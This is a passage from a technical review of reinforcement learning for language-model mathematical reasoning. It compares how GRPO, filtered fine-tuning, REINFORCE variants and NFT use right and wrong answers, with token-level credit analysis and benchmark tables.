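| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 27 |

A token counted as a cliff only if the success rate dropped by at least 18 points, but three models' average drops were well below that on fresh samples. These three models also had the most deterministic cliffs. The Llama cliffs are mostly real. On GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts that continued from before the cliff and 23% of those that continued from after it.

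In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly in two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, sampling 200 continuations for each plausible token at every position they tested. With few continuations, the estimated distribution over final answers fluctuated from one position to the next. With hundreds, it became smooth except at a small number of forks. Their analysis of the largest forks, where at least 20% of the probability moves between answers, covers only 21 of the questions. The solutions were short, at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other. An earlier study with the same approach, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), found forks, some at punctuation marks, in seven kinds of task.

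### Uncertain tokens are not always decisive

Resampling every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use entropy as a substitute. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model gave one token a probability above 0.998. 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones were often word endings or parts of formulas.

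Wang and colleagues then trained models with a variant of GRPO that used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all the tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 higher on AIME 2025, or about two and three more questions. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. The researchers chose the 20% cut-off, though 10% and 50% worked less well. Tokens the model is nearly certain of have tiny gradients, which partly explains the result.

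The inequality above means that a token can be decisive only if it is uncertain, but most uncertain tokens aren't decisive. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked one position from the top 5% by entropy in each of 500 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. They tried each token that had a probability of at least 1% at that position, and ran 128 continuations from it. The success rates of the best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 points on average, and by less than 14.1 points at 90% of positions. These gaps are probably overestimates, because if five tokens all had a true success rate of 50%, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points. Some of the differences are real, however, since a simple linear model could partly predict from the hidden states which token would do better.

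In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, entropy was also an imperfect guide to a token's value. GRPO made some tokens more likely and others less likely, and the gap in success rates between these two groups was widest among the top 40% of tokens by entropy, rather than among only the most uncertain tokens.

### What happens after the fork

Even if a single token determines whether an answer is correct, the right and wrong answers differ from that token on. Consider this problem: "A shop buys 14 crates of 12 bottles, sells 38 bottles and puts the rest on 5 shelves in equal numbers. Each bottle costs $3. What are the bottles on one shelf worth?" One solution is correct, and the other has a single error in the first multiplication.

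| Line | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 × 12 = 168 | 14 × 12 = 158 |
| 2 | 168 − 38 = 130 | 158 − 38 = 120 |
| 3 | 130 ÷ 5 = 26 | 120 ÷ 5 = 24 |
| 4 | 26 × 3 = 78 | 24 × 3 = 72 |

If each number and symbol is one token, each answer has 20 tokens. The answers share the first four, where the gradients cancel, and first differ at the fifth. Of the remaining 15, six are numbers that differ between the answers, and nine match but follow different text.

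In line 2, the wrong answer contains 120 where the right one has 130. A reward of −1 makes 120 less likely after "158 − 38 =", even though 158 − 38 is 120. Costello and colleagues' substitution would replace this penalty with a reward for 130 after "168 − 38 =". These are two different correct subtractions, so there is no reason for their gradients to be equal and opposite.

Identical tokens don't fit the assumption either. Take the minus sign in line 2, and look only at the model's output layer, where a token's gradient is the product of its prediction error $e - \pi$ and the hidden state $h$. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the minus sign has probability 0.9 after 168 and 0.7 after 158, and that the two hidden states have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Writing $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the gradients in the right and wrong answers,

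$$
\begin{aligned}
g_+\cdot g_+ &= 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02 \\
g_+\cdot g_- &= 0.8\,(0.1\times 0.3 + 0.1\times 0.3) = 0.048
\end{aligned}
$$

The cosine between the gradients is +0.8, but the symmetric-gradient argument works only if it is −1. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_+ - g_-$ changes the log-probability of the minus sign in the right answer by $(0.02 - 0.048)\eta = -0.028\eta$. A step of the same size along the substitute, $2g_+$, changes it by $+0.04\eta$, so the two updates move it in opposite directions.

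As with likelihood displacement, the effect is negligible when the later tokens are nearly certain, as they often are in routine arithmetic. The localised-error assumption holds best in this case and fails when the tokens after the error are still substantially uncertain.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* reports that identical tokens in different places usually had similar hidden states. This similarity helps their gradients cancel when right and wrong answers are in the same update. Training software often scatters the answers to one question across several updates. When the researchers kept them together, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training had collapsed, and from 49.1% to 50.2% for Qwen3-4B.

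### Where localisation is least plausible

Nearly half of the 200 wrong answers that Lin and colleagues sorted by type had no miscalculated number, like 158, that a correct one could replace. They found 114 calculation errors, 39 misunderstandings of the question, 25 missing steps and 22 cases where the text degenerated.

A wrong plan can consist entirely of sound steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model's attempt to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. Every token in "5 × 4 = 20" is correct, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so the answer is 19. The mistake is that the model has not checked whether the leading digit needs all four.

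Independent samples may use different methods, as answers B and D to the pen question do. Such samples diverge at the choice of method rather than at the mistake, and almost none of their later steps match.

Long reasoning adds another difficulty, because the model can abandon a line of thought and return to it. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For each sentence, they compared the final answers in 100 continuations that kept it with those in continuations where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned earlier work changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations. But which steps count as decisive depends partly on the test, because calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers interrupted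 the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately.

Deleting the step where an error first appears may not remove the error, because reasoning models often write the same idea again later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) describes. A small share of the tokens can also be a large number in a long solution. If 20% of the tokens are uncertain, as in Wang and colleagues' data, a solution of 4,200 tokens has about 840 uncertain ones.

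A bug in a program can be as small as "<" in place of "<=", but a program can also fail because its whole algorithm is too slow, and two correct programs may have few lines in common. For agents, the mismatch includes text that the model didn't write. Different search queries return different documents, and everything the model writes next depends on them. The resampling studies give little guidance on programs or agents, since most cover only mathematics. Costello and colleagues limit their premise to mathematics problems, although they also apply the method to programming.

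### Training on the decisive tokens

If only a few tokens decide whether an answer is correct, training could give them more of the credit or blame. GRPO can't do this by itself, since it assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer. The most direct remedy is to estimate the success rate at each step by sampling new continuations from it, as VinePPO does. According to *OPPO* (2026), this takes orders of magnitude more computation than scoring whole answers.

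*OPPO* proposes a cheaper estimate that rests on Bayes' rule. For a token $a$ after text $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{right} \mid s)} = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{right})}{P(a \mid s)}$$

If a token is half as common in right answers as in all answers with the same beginning, choosing it halves the chance of success. The method estimates this ratio by comparing the token's probability when the model is given the correct answer with its probability when it isn't. This takes one extra pass over each answer and no new continuations. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) instead hides parts of the reasoning, measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls, and gives more weight to the parts that lower it most when hidden.

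Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, use sensitivity to irrelevant changes as a warning sign. They reword a question, add typos or insert irrelevant context, then measure how much the probability of each token in a fixed answer changes. Tokens whose probability changes more than average get a lower advantage during the first fifth of training. The correction is small. A token three standard deviations less stable than average has its advantage reduced by only 0.03. Accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 was still higher than with GRPO, by 5.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

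These methods differ in which tokens they credit. In Pan and colleagues' measurements, words that signal reflection changed 2.7 times as much as the average token, so their method tends to give less weight to words like "wait". *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also gives sensitive tokens less weight. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concentrate training on many of the same words. Both approaches reportedly outperform training that treats all tokens alike, so better scores don't establish that either has found the tokens responsible for success.

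Ko and colleagues come closest to training on a localised error. At each cliff in solutions to GSM8K training questions, they tested the ten likeliest tokens with 64 continuations each. They then used DPO to make the better tokens more likely than the cliff token after exactly the same text. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were:

| Training | Token positions trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
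|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.2 | 48.1 |
| DPO on whole answers | 1,952,191 | 83.2 | 47.6 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 5,618 | 82.1 | 48.5 |
| Cliffs at the likeliest token, model uncertain | 20,848 | 84.6 | 50.8 |
| Cliffs at a less likely token | 13,236 | 83.1 | 49.1 |

Training on uncertain cliffs gave better results than training on whole answers, with about 1% as many token positions. Training on deterministic cliffs made almost no difference, as one would expect if they are noise. These results are good evidence that a few tokens can provide most of the useful training signal. But Ko and colleagues had to generate thousands of extra continuations to construct these matched pairs, and their loss uses the wrong token as well as the better one. Independently sampled answers supply a matched pair only where they fork, and the token there may not be the decisive one. Having few decisive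 tokens is a reason to concentrate training on forks, but even when a single token makes an answer wrong, hundreds of later tokens may have no counterpart in the right answer.

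## What do wrong answers add in practice?

When training keeps sampling fresh answers, also training on the wrong ones usually adds zero to six points of first-attempt accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. It also helps the model keep a variety of solutions, which raises pass@k at large k. The benefit depends on how much weight the wrong answers get. A fixed penalty of −1 lowered scores in one comparison, and training on wrong answers alone failed completely on one task.

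### Many weightings share one expected step

Suppose training gives every right answer a weight of $a$ and every wrong answer a weight of $-b$. As before, $S$ is an answer's score and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score over the model's own samples is zero, so the expected update for a question is

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[\,c\,S\,] - b\,\mathbb{E}[\,(1-c)\,S\,] = (a+b)\,\mathbb{E}[\,c\,S\,]$$

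The direction is the same for any $a$ and $b$. Even training on wrong answers alone ($a = 0$) has the same expected first step as training on right answers alone ($b = 0$). Dividing both weights by $a+b$ turns each rule into REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of $\beta = b/(a+b)$.

The rules differ in noise. The earlier variance estimate for varied answers becomes $p(1-\beta)^2 + (1-p)\beta^2$ here. The last three columns list its values at three pass rates.

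| Rule | Right, wrong | Baseline | Noise at 0.1 | Noise at 0.5 | Noise at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| REINFORCE with ±1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1, −1 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Wrong answers only | 0, −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pass rate as baseline | 1 − p, −p | p | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Rules with the same expected first step can still produce quite different models, because training takes hundreds of steps, each based on a finite sample. Training on wrong answers alone is noisy on hard questions, while training on right answers alone is noisy on easy ones.

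### A fixed penalty on wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled four answers from the current model to each of 1,024 questions. They compared RAFT, which uses only right answers, with several methods that also use wrong ones. RAFT++ adds to RAFT a correction for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the model and a limit on how much one batch can change the model. The scores are average percentages over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per question.

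| Method | Weight of a wrong answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 0 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 0 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | −1, mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | depends on the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ and REINFORCE treat stale samples the same way, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of wrong answers. Changing the weight of wrong answers from 0 to −1 lowered the score by 2.2 points for Qwen and 3.4 for LLaMA. Step size is an unlikely cause, because Xiong and colleagues tuned each method separately. Noise is more plausible. At a pass rate of 0.1, the ±1 rule has two and a half times the noise of training on right answers alone, and the score fell more for LLaMA, which started with the lower score.

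The noise is worst when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. With a pass rate of 0.05, 81% of groups of four contain no right answer. REINFORCE with ±1 then makes all four answers less likely, although they carry almost no information about what a right answer looks like. In an ablation on the LLaMA model, Xiong and colleagues found that removing such questions raised the training reward more than any other single change. Removing questions with only right answers helped little. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of question and matches GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE comes from discarding questions with no right answer.

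This explanation seems incomplete. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives all answers in an all-wrong group zero weight, yet in the same ablation it did not improve the reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. The two variants use the same questions and differ only in the weights within mixed groups. In a group with one right answer out of four, subtracting the mean gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5, while Reinforce-Rej keeps 1 and −1. The ablation covers one model and does not show why this difference would matter so much.

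GRPO finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points ahead of RAFT++, so using wrong answers well added little to final accuracy here. They differed more during training. RAFT++ learned faster for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it.

### Right answers alone against wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight fresh samples per question in each round. One run used only the right answers and another used only the wrong ones. Their Weighted-REINFORCE method uses both but reduces the weight of right answers to 0.1. They estimated pass@k from 256 samples per test question, and the results below are in per cent.

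| Benchmark and training | k = 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 63.2 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| MATH, right only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| MATH, wrong only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| MATH, GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
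| AIME 2025, before training | 6.1 | 13.8 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 30.8 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, right only | 11.6 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025, wrong only | 10.0 | 19.2 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.3 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025, Weighted-REINFORCE | 10.6 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 56.7 |

Training on right answers alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. Zhu and colleagues report that the model fell behind the untrained model above k = 8, but on MATH it was already behind at k = 4. On AIME 2025 it stayed almost level with the untrained model from k = 16 to k = 128. Training on wrong answers alone improved pass@k over almost the whole range of k. At k = 256, it only equalled the untrained model on MATH, and on AIME 2025 it solved 16 of the 30 questions, compared with the untrained model's 14.

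The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. It was trained with that mode switched off to test whether training would restore the ability. The model reached 94.0% on MATH when trained on wrong answers alone and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three benchmarks.

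Penalising a wrong answer gives the model no better answer to replace it, so the method depends on the model already having good alternatives. Both Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the first already solved 63% of the MATH test questions. At pass rates above one half, training on wrong answers alone is also the less noisy rule. Even so, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued training this way for hundreds of steps. They did not see this decline with Weighted-REINFORCE, apparently because its small weight on right answers was enough to stabilise training.

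### Why training on right answers alone narrows the model

In the word problem that Zhu and colleagues use to explain the difference, 7 and 2 can both lead to a right answer and 6 is wrong. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. One update to the logits, with a step size of 1 along the log-probability gradient, gives:

| Update | 7 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
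| Reward 7 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Penalise 6 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both updates raise the probability of 7 by the same amount, but only the reward lowers the probability of 2. The penalty also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

This explanation compares single samples. The model also samples 2 sometimes, and rewarding it then takes probability from 7. Averaged over all samples, rewarding the right tokens has the same effect on the logits as penalising the wrong one, with changes of +0.15 for 7, +0.06 for 2 and −0.21 for 6. This average update still raises 7, the more likely right token, more than 2, which helps explain why entropy also fell under GRPO in Zhu and colleagues' runs, though more slowly. The extra narrowing from training on right answers alone must come from noise and from how the updates accumulate.

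Questions the model has already solved show how this can happen. Suppose a question has two right answers with probability 0.5 each, and the model never answers it wrongly. GRPO and training on wrong answers alone leave the model unchanged. Filtered fine-tuning trains on whichever answer the model samples. With a step size of 1, that answer's probability rises to 0.73. The next sample will probably be the same answer, which would raise its probability to 0.82. The expected change in the logits is zero at every step, yet the average entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 after one step and 0.52 after two. The updates also shrink as one answer dominates, so the model tends to keep favoring that answer.

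Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Training on right answers alone made entropy fall fastest and produced the largest share of questions for which all eight answers were right. Training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its starting level. But the evidence for the role of solved questions is indirect, because they did not test training on right answers alone with the solved questions removed.

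Xiong and colleagues tested whether low entropy itself slows learning. They relaxed the limit on how much one batch can raise a token's probability, from 20% to 28%, and RAFT++'s entropy fell less on the LLaMA model. The relaxed version overtook ordinary RAFT++ later in training. Wrong answers may therefore help partly by keeping the model's outputs varied, and a developer can preserve some of that variety by other means.

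### Is GRPO filtered fine-tuning with negatives added?

Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO for language models reduces to filtered fine-tuning. They drop the GRPO objective's penalty for drifting from a reference model and assume that the new model stays close enough to the old one for no token to reach the limit on its change. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so they can move the advantage outside the sum over tokens. They then split the answers by correctness, which leaves two weighted sums of token scores, with a positive weight for right answers and a negative weight for wrong ones.

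The algebra is sound, but it uses a broader definition of filtered fine-tuning than usual. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that lowers the probability of an answer, and adding one gives REINFORCE, so the equivalence doesn't show that a developer can discard wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues' experiments do address that question, because they include runs trained only on right answers. They used GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. All the runs sample from the current model, and "both" means that right and wrong answers have weights of equal size. The results are in per cent.

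| Model and task | Start | Right only | Wrong only | Both | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | <0.1 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 35.8 | 57.3 | – | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 82.0 | – | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | <0.1 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | <0.1 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
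| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | <0.1 | 56.9 | – | 54.9 | 56.0 |

Training on both right and wrong answers scored close to GRPO in most rows, which supports the claim that GRPO's exact weights matter little. Adding wrong answers to right ones raised scores on GSM8K by 1.4 to 5.8 points. On Countdown, it lowered the smallest model's score by 6.2 points, raised the next model's by 12.3 and lowered the largest model's by 2.0. Reinforce-Rej drops only whole questions and keeps the wrong answers to the rest, although Samineni and colleagues say it excludes wrong answers. It is therefore nearly the same as their "both" method, and in the two papers this approach performs about as well as GRPO.

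Training on wrong answers alone worked on GSM8K and failed on Countdown, even though Qwen2.5-0.5B started near zero on both. Answer format probably explains the difference. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already tuned for mathematics also started near zero on GSM8K, at 0.07%, and reached 82.4% with GRPO, so it could presumably solve the problems but not in the required format. Penalising badly formatted answers is enough to bring out an existing ability. On Countdown, the models apparently had few correct solutions to give in place of the penalised ones.

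Training on wrong answers also made outputs longer. Samineni and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO divides each answer's update by its length $T$. In effect, the reward becomes $1/T$ for a right answer and $-1/T$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the penalty of one of 1,000. In the Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under "both", but not when the model trained on right answers only. The identity at the start holds only approximately for methods that divide by length.

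### A supervised loss that uses wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reach GRPO from the opposite side, by asking how ordinary maximum likelihood could learn from wrong answers. The old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a mixture of its right answers and its wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi_+ + (1-p)\,\pi_-$$

Filtered fine-tuning trains the new model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi_+$. If we put $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_+$ and rearrange, the new model also implies a distribution of wrong answers:

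$$\pi_-^{\theta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - p\,\pi_\theta}{1-p}$$

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) raises the likelihood of right answers under $\pi_\theta$ and of wrong answers under $\pi_-^{\theta}$. Making a wrong answer more likely under the second distribution makes it less likely under the first. With $R = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the loss for a wrong answer is

$$-\log \frac{1 - pR}{1-p}$$

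At the first step $R = 1$, and differentiating gives each wrong answer's score a weight of $-p/(1-p)$, compared with 1 for a right answer. In the pen question, three of the four answers are right, so $p = 0.75$ and the weights are 1 and −3. Multiplying by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p} \approx 0.58$ gives 0.58 and −1.73, which are GRPO's advantages. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any group of on-policy samples.

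They also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with this loss on wrong answers alone would recover the exact distribution of right answers. In that limit, right and wrong answers therefore carry equivalent information if the old model and its pass rate are known. This is a more careful version of the intuition behind the symmetric-gradient argument, and it doesn't assume anything about where errors occur.

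Chen and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 competition problems, sampling fresh answers throughout training. In the results below, RFT is filtered fine-tuning repeated on those fresh samples, and DAPO is a GRPO variant that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The figures are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Start | RFT | GRPO | DAPO | NFT |
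|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | – | 59.9 | 59.2 |

Training on wrong answers as well as right ones added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Right answers alone supplied about 80% of NFT's total gain for both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more in larger models, but size is not the only difference between the two, because only the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, had extra mathematical pre-training. Entropy fell under RFT and rose under NFT and DAPO.

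For the smaller model, NFT beat GRPO by 2.2 points. The two methods have the same on-policy gradient but treat stale samples differently. The 2.2-point gap is larger than GRPO's 1.2-point lead over RFT, just as the gap between RAFT and RAFT++ on Qwen was larger than the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. NFT's loss can penalise a wrong token more heavily when its probability has risen since sampling, but Chen and colleagues found that performance declined when they let that penalty grow large.

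### When filtered fine-tuning draws its answers only once

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports the largest gap between GRPO and well-tuned filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems, such as finding the sum of the multiples of 7 between 7 and 32 after tripling each one. Filtered fine-tuning sampled 192 answers to each question from the base model and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO sampled new answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of filtered fine-tuning but only one for GRPO, and registered the main predictions before training. Scores are the percentage of 300 test problems answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

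| Training questions | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 from the mixed set that the model sometimes solves | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning barely changed the result. When the training set was mixed, most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems, and it solved slightly fewer after GRPO. GRPO therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve.

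Question weighting probably accounts for part of the gap. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so easy questions supplied most of the training data. Hard questions made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 7.5% of the correct answers. GRPO sampled each question equally often and gave more weight to rare successes. It also stopped training on questions as the model mastered them. The share of groups with identical rewards rose from about 28% at the start of the mixed runs to about 65% at the end.

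Removing uninformative questions in advance did not recover most of GRPO's advantage, although Chaudhry expected it to. Filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower with the 73 selected questions than with the full mixed set. That difference is close to the variation of up to 2.3 points from evaluating the same model on different machines, so it shows only that selection did not help. Selecting questions once also can't reproduce GRPO's selection, which changes as the model improves.

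Fresh samples helped more. Chaudhry repeated filtered fine-tuning for three rounds on the selected questions, each time drawing answers from the latest model. The score rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. Some of this gain may have come from training for more steps and on more answers. The remaining 70% of the gap reflects the combined effect of wrong answers, a higher learning rate, more samples, different question weights and 300 refreshes instead of three.

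These results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, who filtered samples from the current model in every round and had hundreds of thousands of questions. Chaudhry studied one artificial task and one model, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Limiting the number of correct answers kept per question, as in ReST-EM, might also have helped the filtered version on hard problems.

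### Which comparisons isolate the wrong answers?

Fixed weights give the cleanest test because they leave the expected first step for the whole batch unchanged, apart from the effect of dividing by length. If the weight of a wrong answer depends on the pass rate, adding wrong answers also changes how much each question counts. In NFT, for example, adding them multiplies a question's expected update by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. If the other weights stay the same, this factor is 10 for a question with a pass rate of 0.9 and only 1.1 for a question with a pass rate of 0.1.

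| Comparison | Change in points | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ to REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues | −2.2 and −3.4 | very little |
| Right only to wrong only on MATH, Zhu and colleagues | +1.6 at k = 1, +5.7 at k = 256 | number of answers per update |
| RAFT++ to GRPO, Xiong and colleagues | +0.2 and +0.8 | question weights |
| RFT to NFT, Chen and colleagues | +3.4 and +6.4 | question weights |
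| Filtered fine-tuning to GRPO, Chaudhry | +8.4 to +10.9 | question weights, freshness, learning rate, number of steps |

The gains are larger in comparisons where more other things change, so not all of Chaudhry's gap should be credited to the wrong answers. The two cleanest comparisons give conflicting results, but they measure different things. Xiong and colleagues added a fixed penalty for wrong answers to training on right ones, and much of the harm came from groups in which every answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues replaced right answers with wrong ones, on a benchmark that was fairly easy for the model.

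A better test of GRPO, which none of these studies ran, would train only on right answers, weight each one by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and skip groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. For large groups, this has the same expected first step as GRPO on every question, so any difference in the final scores would come from noise and later steps.

### How much weight should wrong answers get?

On hard tasks, wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, calculate how often an answer receives a positive or a negative advantage in a group of $N$:

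$$P(A>0) = p\,(1-p^{N-1}), \qquad P(A<0) = (1-p)\,\big(1-(1-p)^{N-1}\big)$$

With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, about 10% of answers get a positive advantage and 47% a negative one. The remaining 43% are in groups with no right answer and get zero advantage. Sana and colleagues argue that the negative updates can therefore dominate, and they multiply each negative advantage by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They tested this method on TeleLogs, a task of diagnosing faults in 5G networks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

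| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mean length in tokens | 16 | 225 | 471 | 653 | 715 | 696 |

An intermediate weight on wrong answers worked best. GRPO scored 0.73, while a version that sets $\alpha$ from the ratio of positive to negative advantages, with a minimum of 0.4, scored 0.84. With zero weight, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave 16-token answers, yet its reward was almost as high as GRPO's. Solved questions can't have caused this collapse, because this method subtracts the group mean, which gives them zero weight even at $\alpha = 0$.

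The argument from counting signs is flawed because advantages in a group add up to zero, so the few right answers already carry as much total weight as the many wrong ones. Wrong answers can still dominate if they are longer, since this method sums over all tokens. Giving wrong answers less weight may also help by limiting noise or likelihood displacement. It also shifts weight towards hard questions, because it multiplies each question's expected update by $1-(1-\alpha)p$.

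On Countdown, the automatic version helped most early in training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four numbers to combine, it scored 0.54 after 200 steps, compared with 0.40 for GRPO, but both had reached 0.58 after 1,000. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it kept a lead over GRPO of 0.65 to 0.58.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of right answers, while Sana and colleagues reduced the weight of wrong ones. Both changes helped, possibly because each reduced the influence of the more common outcome. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' model solved most of its questions, while Sana and colleagues' models solved few of theirs. A baseline equal to the pass rate makes this adjustment automatically, but fixed weights don't change with the pass rate, so weights that suit one task can fail on another.

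### Which wrong answers are informative?

A checker gives the same reward to an answer in the wrong format, a random guess and a careful solution with one false step. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested whether convincing mistakes teach a model more than other mistakes. They used GRPO with a reversed reward to train a separate model to produce wrong answers with sound-looking reasoning. A scoring model judged how convincing the reasoning was. They then used DPO to further train models that had already gone through GRPO, pairing each model's own right answers with either ordinary or convincing wrong ones.

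The averages below are percentages across seven benchmarks. They are higher than the paper's averages because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Model | After GRPO | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

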